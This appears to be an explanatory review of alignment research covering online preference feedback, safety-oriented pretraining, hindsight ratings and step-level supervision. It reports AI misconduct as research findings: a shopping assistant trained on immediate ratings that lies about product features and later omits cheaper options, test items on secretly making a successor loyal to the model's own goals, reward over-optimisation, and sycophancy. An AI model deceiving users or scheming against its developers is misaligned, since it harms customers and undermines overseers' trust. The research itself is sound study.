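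The researchers update the policy using the reward model's estimate, p, of the probability that the first answer beats the second. The first answer gets a signal of p − ½ and the second gets ½ − p. If p is 0.7, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions.

Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could lower the learning rate or go back to a version from before the collapse, but both gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. If ε were 0.02, the two signals in the example would become +0.22 and −0.18.

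A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the constant can't make every answer more likely. If the researchers sampled from the policy's full distribution, the constant's effect would cancel out on average. But they sample each token from only the five most likely ones, so the constant tends to move probability towards those five and away from the many unlikely tokens. This may be why the policy doesn't drift into nonsense, though the experiment shows only that the constant works.

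### Asking where the reward model is unsure

The fourth method requires an estimate of how uncertain the reward model is about each comparison. To get one, the researchers attach 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which gives its own score. Each network has a fixed random part and a part that learns from the comparisons. Training makes the scores agree where there is enough data, but the random parts keep them different elsewhere, so disagreement among the scores indicates uncertainty. The networks increase the reward model's parameter count by less than 5%.

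Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every small network predicts the probability that the first answer would win, and the method sends the judge the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero. Another judgement would provide little information because every network already predicts that people would be evenly split. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice will be evidence against half of the networks' predictions.

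In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", so choosing between them shows which reading the judge prefers.

### Ten times fewer labels, or a thousand

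The tenfold saving comes from the complete method, which combines fresh answers, a continually updated reward model, the nudge and the chosen comparisons. Periodic and ordinary online training also did much better than offline training, so timing accounts for some of the benefit. An online method without a reward model improved on offline training but was not competitive with the methods that had one.

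Online training's need for fewer comparisons doesn't seem to depend on generating far more text. As the paper describes them, the online methods write about 32 answers per comparison, or 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. Offline training writes two answers per prompt for the judge and two more while training the policy, or 800,000 for 200,000 comparisons. With the same number of comparisons, however, online training would write eight times as many answers.

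Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million comparisons, their method would match offline training on a billion. They measure performance by the win rate against the starting model, and fit each method's results with a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of comparisons. The curve reaches 50% when n equals a, and b sets how fast the remaining losses disappear. Doubling n multiplies the share of losses by 2^(−b).

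Suppose the online method with chosen comparisons has constants a₁ and b₁, and the offline method has a₀ and b₀. Offline training with m comparisons matches the online method with n when

(m/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁), which gives m = a₀(n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀).

Dividing by n gives the saving:

m/n = C × n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where C = a₀ / a₁^(b₁/b₀).

If the exponents are equal, the online method saves the same factor however many comparisons it uses. If b₁ is larger, the saving grows as a power of n. Taking the headline figures as exact, the saving rises from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million. That is a hundredfold rise over a fiftyfold increase in data, so

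b₁/b₀ − 1 = log 100 / log 50 ≈ 1.18.

The online exponent would then be slightly more than twice the offline one, and the saving would grow a little faster than the number of comparisons.

The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, especially on the offline side. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, and the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. If the saving at 20,000 comparisons stayed tenfold, an offline exponent 10% higher would make the saving at a million about 460-fold, and one 10% lower would make it about 2,600-fold.

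The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison, which can't be quite right. On a prompt with one short correct answer, such as the question about the comment, both models may give the same answer, and a tie counts as 50%. If this happened on a tenth of the prompts, no policy could exceed a 95% win rate.

A large saving in labels can also arise because more offline data adds little. Hou and colleagues found weak returns to more preference data, and Aouad and colleagues found that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of a logarithm. If offline results barely improve with more data, matching even a modest improvement would take an enormous number of offline comparisons. The projection therefore gives little idea of how much better the answers would be.

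### One simulator for training and testing

A simulator trained on real human feedback made all the choices in this experiment. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the policy, and drew each choice at random with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. The same simulator, rather than people, then judged the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Offline training used the same simulator, so the comparison between methods was fair in that respect. But a policy that learns the simulator's preferences faster also learns its mistakes faster, and both raise its score when the same simulator is used for testing. Separate human judges, or even a different reward model, could have shown how much of the gain carried over beyond that simulator.

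The simulator's randomness also suits the reward model, which assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but people's mistakes are less regular. If raters share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, all 100 small networks will learn it, as happened with the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. The networks' predictions will then agree, so the method will not prioritize collecting more feedback about the bias.

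Human feedback would also arrive more slowly. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes just over 300 batches. If raters needed an hour for each batch, training would take about 13 days without a break, and the hardware would be idle most of the time. Developers could let training run ahead of the raters, but the policy would then learn from judgements of answers from a slightly older version of itself.

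Outside researchers can't easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to provide enough detail for others to reproduce it, and their prompts come from an internal collection. There appears to be no independent replication so far, and no comparable recent test with human raters. The study also measured only preference, not truthfulness or safety. Its one worked example of a better answer, a mathematics problem that the offline policy gets wrong because of an algebra slip, is too little to show that online feedback made the model more capable.

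### Why fresh answers help

Some of the advantage of online training appears even without new labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies on four preference datasets, relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The offline policies learned directly from the stored comparisons. For the online policies, the researchers trained a preference model on the same comparisons and used it to judge the policy's new answers throughout training. Both used the same loss function.

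The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. They were also generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was clearest for summaries and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and for conversations from Chatbot Arena.

The team then tested several explanations. One was that online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved all the answer pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Except on the Arena data, this policy did hardly better than ordinary offline training, even though it had the same prompts, answers and judgements as the online run. The order of the pairs evidently mattered, and a comparison seems to help most when it concerns answers that the policy is likely to write at that point in training.

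Offline training improved the policy only slightly over its starting model when both answers in every pair came from a strong, fully trained online policy. It worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, which makes the data resemble the first stage of online training. A developer may therefore gain less from buying comparisons of another model's excellent answers than from collecting comparisons of the policy's own mediocre ones.

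Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies even though they were worse at telling the better of two stored answers from the worse one. Offline policies picked the better answer 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies stayed near or below 50%, so better classification doesn't explain the online advantage either. A gap between online and offline training also remained on most datasets with a simpler loss that only imitated the winning answers, so the usual loss, which contrasts good and bad answers, is not the only cause.

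Slight shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the order was much more mixed up. This suggests that a policy can tolerate judgements that arrive somewhat late, which would make online feedback from people more practical. However, the experiment used a model as the judge and doesn't show how many days of delay would be acceptable.

The online policies in this study still depended on a preference model that was trained only once and became less accurate as the policies moved away from the original answers. Asghari and colleagues kept collecting labels on the new answers, which should correct some of those errors. Gao and colleagues had predicted such a benefit but not tested it.

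### Whether choosing the comparisons helps

The idea of choosing comparisons by uncertainty comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a small reward model on top of it. The system generated 100 answers to each prompt and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Their best method needed only about 3,000 queries to match the performance of random comparisons with 30,000.

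A simulator again supplied the feedback and the evaluation. Its judgements matched those of real people on about 75% of comparisons in Anthropic's datasets. They were also quite random, since two judgements of the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average.

The group's best method in 2024 was double Thompson sampling, not the variance rule it later used. Double Thompson sampling picks one of the small networks at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this with another network until it has two different answers, so both have some chance of being the best. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used questions on bad answers whose exact quality didn't matter. In the 2026 study the policy keeps improving, so its 16 answers may include fewer bad ones and the variance rule may waste fewer questions.

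There is also a theoretical reason why the choice of rule matters. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) study a case with one good answer, A, and two bad ones, B and C. A common approach favours answers whose quality relative to A is uncertain, so it keeps choosing B and C. But it compares them with each other, which gives no information about A. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for an extremely long time. A rule that scores pairs, like the variance rule, would compare A with B instead, provided that the policy still generates A often enough for it to be among the candidates.

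Other groups have found different results on how much it helps to choose which comparisons to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained using online DPO and automated judges. With the same number of labels, chosen comparisons gave no consistent improvement over random ones, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers suspect that a modern model's own answers are already so informative that a random pair is nearly as good as any other.

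Their rule was quite different from Google DeepMind's. It selected the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs that the policy itself rated furthest apart. It had no separate reward model and no ensemble to distinguish real uncertainty from a close call. The result is good evidence against their rule, but it doesn't refute the variance rule.

Choosing comparisons did help in one fragile case, harmlessness training for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Random comparisons lowered average benchmark accuracy by about 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, mostly because some runs collapsed, while chosen comparisons left it almost unchanged. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting model while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks. A win rate from the judge that trained the policy is therefore weak evidence of real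 improvement, and it is the only measure Asghari and colleagues report.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) got better results with a rule closer to Google DeepMind's. An ensemble votes on the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If its members disagree, the label comes from a reward model standing in for human judges. If they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label, so the policy still learns from that prompt. A separate language model judged the finished policies on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the length-corrected win rates, with the number of comparisons from the reward model in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose answers.

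| Model | Before online training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6 after 6,600 comparisons. Online DPO, also an online method, had about the same score after 38,400, nearly six times as many. Some of this difference may come from the ensemble's own labels rather than from better questions. But when Singhal and colleagues sent prompts to the judge at random and changed nothing else, the 1-billion-parameter model did worse in all three paired runs, so the choice of prompts mattered. The results for the largest model come from a single run, and on the smallest model the results for AERO and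 SEA are too close to separate.

The best pairs may also depend on where the answers come from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 open models and compared nine ways of pairing them, including random choice, double Thompson sampling and a version of the variance rule. Two new rules that chose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality did best overall. The researchers report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labels that fixed datasets needed, though a language model supplied them.

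This fits the finding by Pukdee and colleagues that a reward model learns large differences from fewer examples. It seems to conflict with the negative result for online DPO, where the rule also favoured large predicted differences. But thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs of answers that differ clearly in quality, while answers from a single policy may all be about equally good. If so, favouring large gaps is useful for building a shared dataset but less useful for online training.

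### The saving in parameters

The Google DeepMind study trained policies of only one size, so its results don't show what increase in model size would be equivalent to needing ten times fewer labels. It could be a large increase or almost none, depending on how much a larger Gemma would have gained from the same comparisons.

AERO's results on AlpacaEval 2 allow a rough comparison between online training and model size. Before online training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 21.6 points more than the 1-billion-parameter one. AERO added 3.7 points to the smaller model's score, which is about the gain that trend predicts for a model with 1.4 times as many parameters. The two models come from different Llama versions, so the trend reflects more than size. Both had already received instruction and preference training, so the estimate covers the effect of a further round, not of preference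 training as a whole.

The larger model gained more, at 14.7 points, although it received fewer comparisons from the judge. It also gained 0.64 on the Bradley–Terry scale, against 0.41 for the smaller model. In this case, online feedback widened the larger model's lead rather than making up for the smaller model's size.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a larger policy would make online training unnecessary. They trained policies of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same preference model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the policies grew, but it was still there at 11 billion parameters. They expect a larger preference model to widen the gap again by improving the online policies. These were T5 models, which are older and weaker than the Gemma and Llama models in the later studies, and a gold model judged their outputs.

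A direct test would be to train the 27-billion-parameter Gemma offline on 20,000 comparisons, then have people choose between its answers and those of the 9-billion-parameter model trained online on the same number.

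## Preference signals in pretraining and after consequences are known

Online feedback changes when judgements arrive within preference training. Developers can also introduce preference signals before that stage, while the base model is still learning to predict text, or later, after a user has acted on an answer and seen the result.

### Marking text as good or bad

A base model learns to imitate everything in its training text, including insults, leaked personal details and badly written code. Preference training then has to suppress behaviour the model has already learned. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the problem during pretraining instead.

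Their best method was conditional training. An automatic scorer rates every sentence of the training text, or every line of code. The researchers put a "good" marker in front of each piece that scores above a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model learns to predict the text and the markers in the usual way. When people use the finished model, the system first gives it the "good" marker.

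In a hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 replies to a certain kind of post are insults. An ordinary model learns to write an insult about 10% of the time. If the scorer catches nine of the insults, the other 91 replies get the "good" marker, and only one of them is an insult. A model prompted with that marker therefore writes insults about 1% of the time. The model still trains on the insults, so it can learn language and facts from them, which it couldn't do if the researchers had deleted them.

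Korbak and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal details, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Despite the paper's title, nobody compared answers for this experiment. A toxicity classifier scored the first task, software that looks for details such as names and addresses scored the second, and a style checker scored the third, each rating one piece of text at a time.

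The models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score to about a thirteenth of its original value, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. But the researchers measured toxicity with the same classifier that had placed the markers, so the result leaves out any insults the classifier misses. In the invented example, this measurement would show no insults.

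Conditional training did little harm to the models' ability with ordinary text. They predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than standard models and did about as well on tests of language understanding, though they were worse at programming. Deleting low-scoring documents was also effective, and it was the best method for code style. But on two of the three tasks it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of GPT-3, a distance the researchers used as a rough measure of lost ability.

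They then compared marking all of the text with marking only the last part. They took standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and used conditional training for the rest. On the personal-details task, where lower scores are better, the models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers on the last half and 0.0023 with markers on the last tenth. They also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to extract personal details. It took ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to make the model with markers throughout do as badly as a fine-tuned one did after one round. The model was more resistant but still not safe, because its score was still getting worse after ten rounds.

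Starting earlier also meant marking two to ten times as much text, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the signal's timing from that of its amount. The researchers conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. But even the last tenth is a far larger share than developers normally use for fine-tuning, which gives fine-tuning an advantage in this comparison. The comparison is less informative about reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried but left out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their tests. They also didn't test whether the low scores would persist after further training on unrelated data.

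### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Safety Pretraining*, using a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to rate web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

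After pretraining, every model received the same instruction training, which included safety examples, and most harmful requests then failed on all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
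| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training only on harmless text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) makes the related argument that a model can combine what it learned from entirely safe text into unsafe behaviour.

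Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, much like the "bad" marker in conditional training. When the finished model answers, the system generates several continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag. With the tags, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 30% when the researchers added tags only during instruction training.

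The model with the 8% rate seems also to have had the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons, which had already lowered the rate to 20% without any tags. They probably explain much of the difference, so the result is weaker evidence for an early signal than it appears. Searching among several continuations also takes more computation per answer.

The researchers report that the safety-trained model did about as well as the standard one on nine ability benchmarks. They sorted, rewrote and tagged text using ratings from language models and classifiers, not comparisons between answers. The result is therefore about what a model reads in pretraining and doesn't show that preference judgements work better at that stage.

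### Adding text about AI systems

A model may also learn how an AI assistant behaves from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They filtered most of it out for one model. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face important decisions and choose either well or badly.

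The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question asks the model to design its successor, and the model can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to comply. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions, and the researchers held out the rest. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned answer.

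| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The low rate on held-out questions suggests that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task. Larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters, wrote some of the good examples, so they may account for part of the improvement.

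All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO with 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Both models had the same number of parameters and the same preference training, so the 25-point difference very probably comes from the pretraining text.

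The comparison is weaker evidence about what preference training can do by itself. Only about 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety, and most of those dealt with users' harmful requests rather than AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Pairs covering the same situations as the synthetic documents might have closed much of the gap.

The model with bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in later training if the model has learned to represent it clearly. This would fit the finding by Maini and colleagues that training a model only on harmless text made it less safe.

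The good examples lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. The researchers call this drop minimal, though the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell by 11 points. They trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the decline is due to chance. Like the rewriting experiment, this one adds and removes text, and it uses preference judgements only afterwards, in DPO.

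### How early the signal has to come

Several members of the group that rewrote harmful text later varied when in pretraining the rewritten text and refusals were introduced. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again used models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained three models on harmless text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten text and refusals. They trained a fourth model on harmless text alone throughout.

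With ordinary sampling, the models were generally safest when the change came after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. But when the system used warning tags to choose among continuations, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because it gave the model the most time to learn what the tag means.

A later start again meant less safety text, but here the model that saw the most wasn't always the safest, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety, but this is still a guess. The variation they report for ordinary sampling seems to come from repeated answers by the same models, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

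Starting early did not visibly reduce ability. The average benchmark score was 37.2% when starting at the beginning, 36.7% when starting 20% of the way through, 35.6% when starting 60% of the way through, and 36.1% with harmless text only. On a test of general knowledge, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7%, and the model trained only on harmless text scored 6.0%. Rewriting a harmful page keeps some facts that excluding it would lose, which may explain part of this difference.

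Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples much later could also work. They trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from good examples. After fine-tuning and DPO, it chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining. The later-trained model had a higher average ability score (47% against 45%) but scored 4 points lower on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

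This makes it harder to argue that alignment has to begin with the first tokens of pretraining. The findings may conflict with those of Korbak and colleagues because the models had to learn different things. Korbak and colleagues' models had to stop producing common patterns in web text, while those of Tice and colleagues had to learn how an AI assistant behaves in unusual situations, which a few hundred million tokens may be enough to teach. A late stage is also more practical, since developers can add it to an existing model and try again if it fails.

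*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes using an already trained model during a new model's pretraining to judge several possible continuations of a passage for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The trained model can also rewrite poor text before the new model learns from it. This brings online feedback into pretraining, but what the new model learns depends on the old model's preferences and mistakes.

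### Judging answers after their consequences

In ordinary preference training, raters judge an answer as soon as they read it. The value of advice often depends on what happens when someone follows it, so raters have to guess, and the answer influences their guess. If a shopping assistant exaggerates, customers expect a good purchase and give high ratings, so training on those ratings rewards the exaggeration.

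In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rater's judgement until after a simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates what the customer discovers about the product. The rater then chooses between two conversations. The simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the assistant claimed about it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false expectations.

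In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Only the assistant can see the product details. The researchers score the result as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks 8K resolution. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

| Television | Price | Resolution | Usefulness score, if B lacks 8K |
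|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

An assistant trained with immediate feedback claimed that product B had 8K resolution and could play 3D films, although B's product details listed it as unable to play them. The customer bought B. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended product C. A rater who sees only the conversations would think the first assistant saved the customer $428. A rater who also learns that B lacks the required resolution would prefer the second assistant.

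The researchers trained assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons per task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 served as customer, rater and outcome simulator. They then had 200 people use the 8-billion-parameter assistants to shop in ten scenarios, with half the participants assigned to each version.

| Result for human participants | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
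|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

At first, participants were about equally satisfied with both assistants. An ordinary preference test would therefore have shown almost no difference between them, even though one helped people and the other left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

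The experiment shows that immediate feedback can cause this failure, but not how common it is. The assistant always knew things the customer didn't, and the customer had no other way to check. Participants read prewritten answers and spent no real money. The simulated rater seems to have been a fair stand-in for people, since it agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked.

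Hindsight didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In another example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks the customer needed, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the more expensive one, which gives a usefulness score of 770 / 950, or 0.81. During training, customers had learned only whether the product they bought met their requirement, so they couldn't object when the assistant left out a cheaper option.

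The training algorithm also mattered. With immediate feedback, PPO and DPO gave the 7-billion-parameter assistant nearly the same satisfaction in simulation, but usefulness fell to −0.71 with PPO and −0.51 with DPO. This may be because PPO also learns the rater's mistakes better.

Training on shopping conversations also affected other behaviour. On tests for invented information, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight feedback. Sycophancy fell slightly with hindsight feedback and rose slightly with immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues don't report tests of general ability such as mathematics, and they didn't train the assistants further to see whether the improvement would last.

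Some evidence from everyday use suggests that early ratings mislead. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a language model's answers immediately and again after acting on them. They often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. OpenAI showed a similar concern after the GPT-4o update, when it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. However, real delayed ratings take time to collect, and an outcome may depend on much besides the answer.

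### What these experiments show about size

In their one comparison of model size, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter outcome simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, usefulness was 0.18 with the large simulator, 0.12 with the small one and −0.71 with immediate feedback. Showing the rater an outcome mattered far more than making the simulator ten times larger, and the difference between the simulators is small enough to be chance. The 70-billion-parameter model may still have acted as the rater in both cases, so this doesn't show that a small model could both simulate outcomes and rate them.

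The four pretraining experiments with published results each used a single model size. They show that changing the pretraining text, or when the model sees it, can have a large effect without adding parameters. They don't show how much larger an ordinarily pretrained model would have to be to match that effect, because nobody measured how much the same scores would improve in a larger model. Comparing the experiments doesn't help either, since one measures toxic words, two measure compliance with harmful requests and one measures choices in imagined situations.

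The effect of pretraining may grow with model size. Larger models forget less when trained further, which would make both good and bad behaviors learned in pretraining harder to remove. Tice and colleagues also cite work suggesting that early tendencies have more influence in larger models. But leading developers now train models for much longer after pretraining, which could weaken the influence of a few early examples.

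Cost is probably the main reason for the lack of comparisons across model sizes. Each full pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Their late stage used about 1/550 as many tokens, which would take roughly 36 hours at the same rate, plus fine-tuning. Researchers could therefore repeat the late stage on existing base models of several sizes, even where pretraining each one from scratch would be too expensive.

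## Feedback on reasoning and the capability it adds

Mathematics is a good test of whether better feedback can replace size in making a model more capable, because a program can check the answers, so the results don't depend on raters' preferences. Feedback has greatly improved models without increasing their size, but the gains depended heavily on what the base model could already do.

### A small model with a verifier

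*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that many of the later studies use. It has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution written in words.

As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the written solutions and had it give one answer per problem. For the alternative, they fine-tuned a model more briefly, and this generator wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a verifier, a separate model of the same size, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

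With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter pair did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as roughly equal to a thirtyfold increase in model size. As with InstructGPT, the factor is the ratio of the two sizes tested, but here the scores were close, so it is nearer to a real equivalence. It applies only to the full training set. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help at all, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems than the small one before it began to help.

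The comparison is also between a small model with the method and a large model without it. A verifier improved the 175-billion-parameter model too.

The small model also needed about seven times as much computation per problem as the large one. It could write and check about 14 solutions with the computation the large model used for one answer. A developer might still prefer the small model because it fits on cheaper hardware. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400, then fell, which the researchers attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is another case of over-optimisation, here with a reward model trained on correct answers instead of preferences.

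Cobbe and colleagues also varied the two models' sizes separately. A large model writing solutions for a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier. They suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution, which a small network can learn. A verifier of any size can only choose among the solutions it receives, so it can't help with a problem that the solution-writing model never solves.

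The researchers estimated from the trend in their fine-tuned models that solving 80% of the test problems without a verifier would take 10^16 parameters. A year later, a DeepMind group solved 87% with 70 billion parameters, about 140,000 times fewer. That group used verifiers and further training, but the base model also mattered. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had solved 55% of the problems with fine-tuning and a verifier, while DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model solved 85% with nearly the same method. Its base model came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who had trained it on almost five times as much text as GPT-3.

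### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) investigated what feedback on the final answer alone misses. Outcome supervision, which Cobbe and colleagues used, gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step of the reasoning.

In their purest form of outcome supervision, the researchers gave the model five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem and trained it to imitate those with the right final answer. They repeated this for several rounds. In the simplest form of process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the solutions that people had written for GSM8K, so every step served as an example. They also asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, which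 gave them 9,856 labelled steps for training a verifier.

The last column of the table shows, among solutions with a correct final answer, the share in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

| What the model learned from | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
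| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Verifier trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Verifier trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers but differed in the reasoning they produced. Outcome supervision needed much less labeling, since it requires only a number for each problem. On a problem asking how many face masks a man uses in two days, the outcome-trained model gave the correct answer, 12, but wrote in its solution that "there are 2 days in a day". That explanation would confuse a student, but a test of final answers would count the solution as correct.

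The figures for reasoning are rough because each comes from 200 problems and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

The predictions of the verifiers trained on final answers matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. When they used such a verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of checking the final answer directly, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for judging correctly whether a whole solution is right, and argues that this also makes the model better at checking individual steps.

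The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields a bad step can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving a higher rating.

### 800,000 labelled steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. They used GPT-4's base model to write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. The training set contains about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions.

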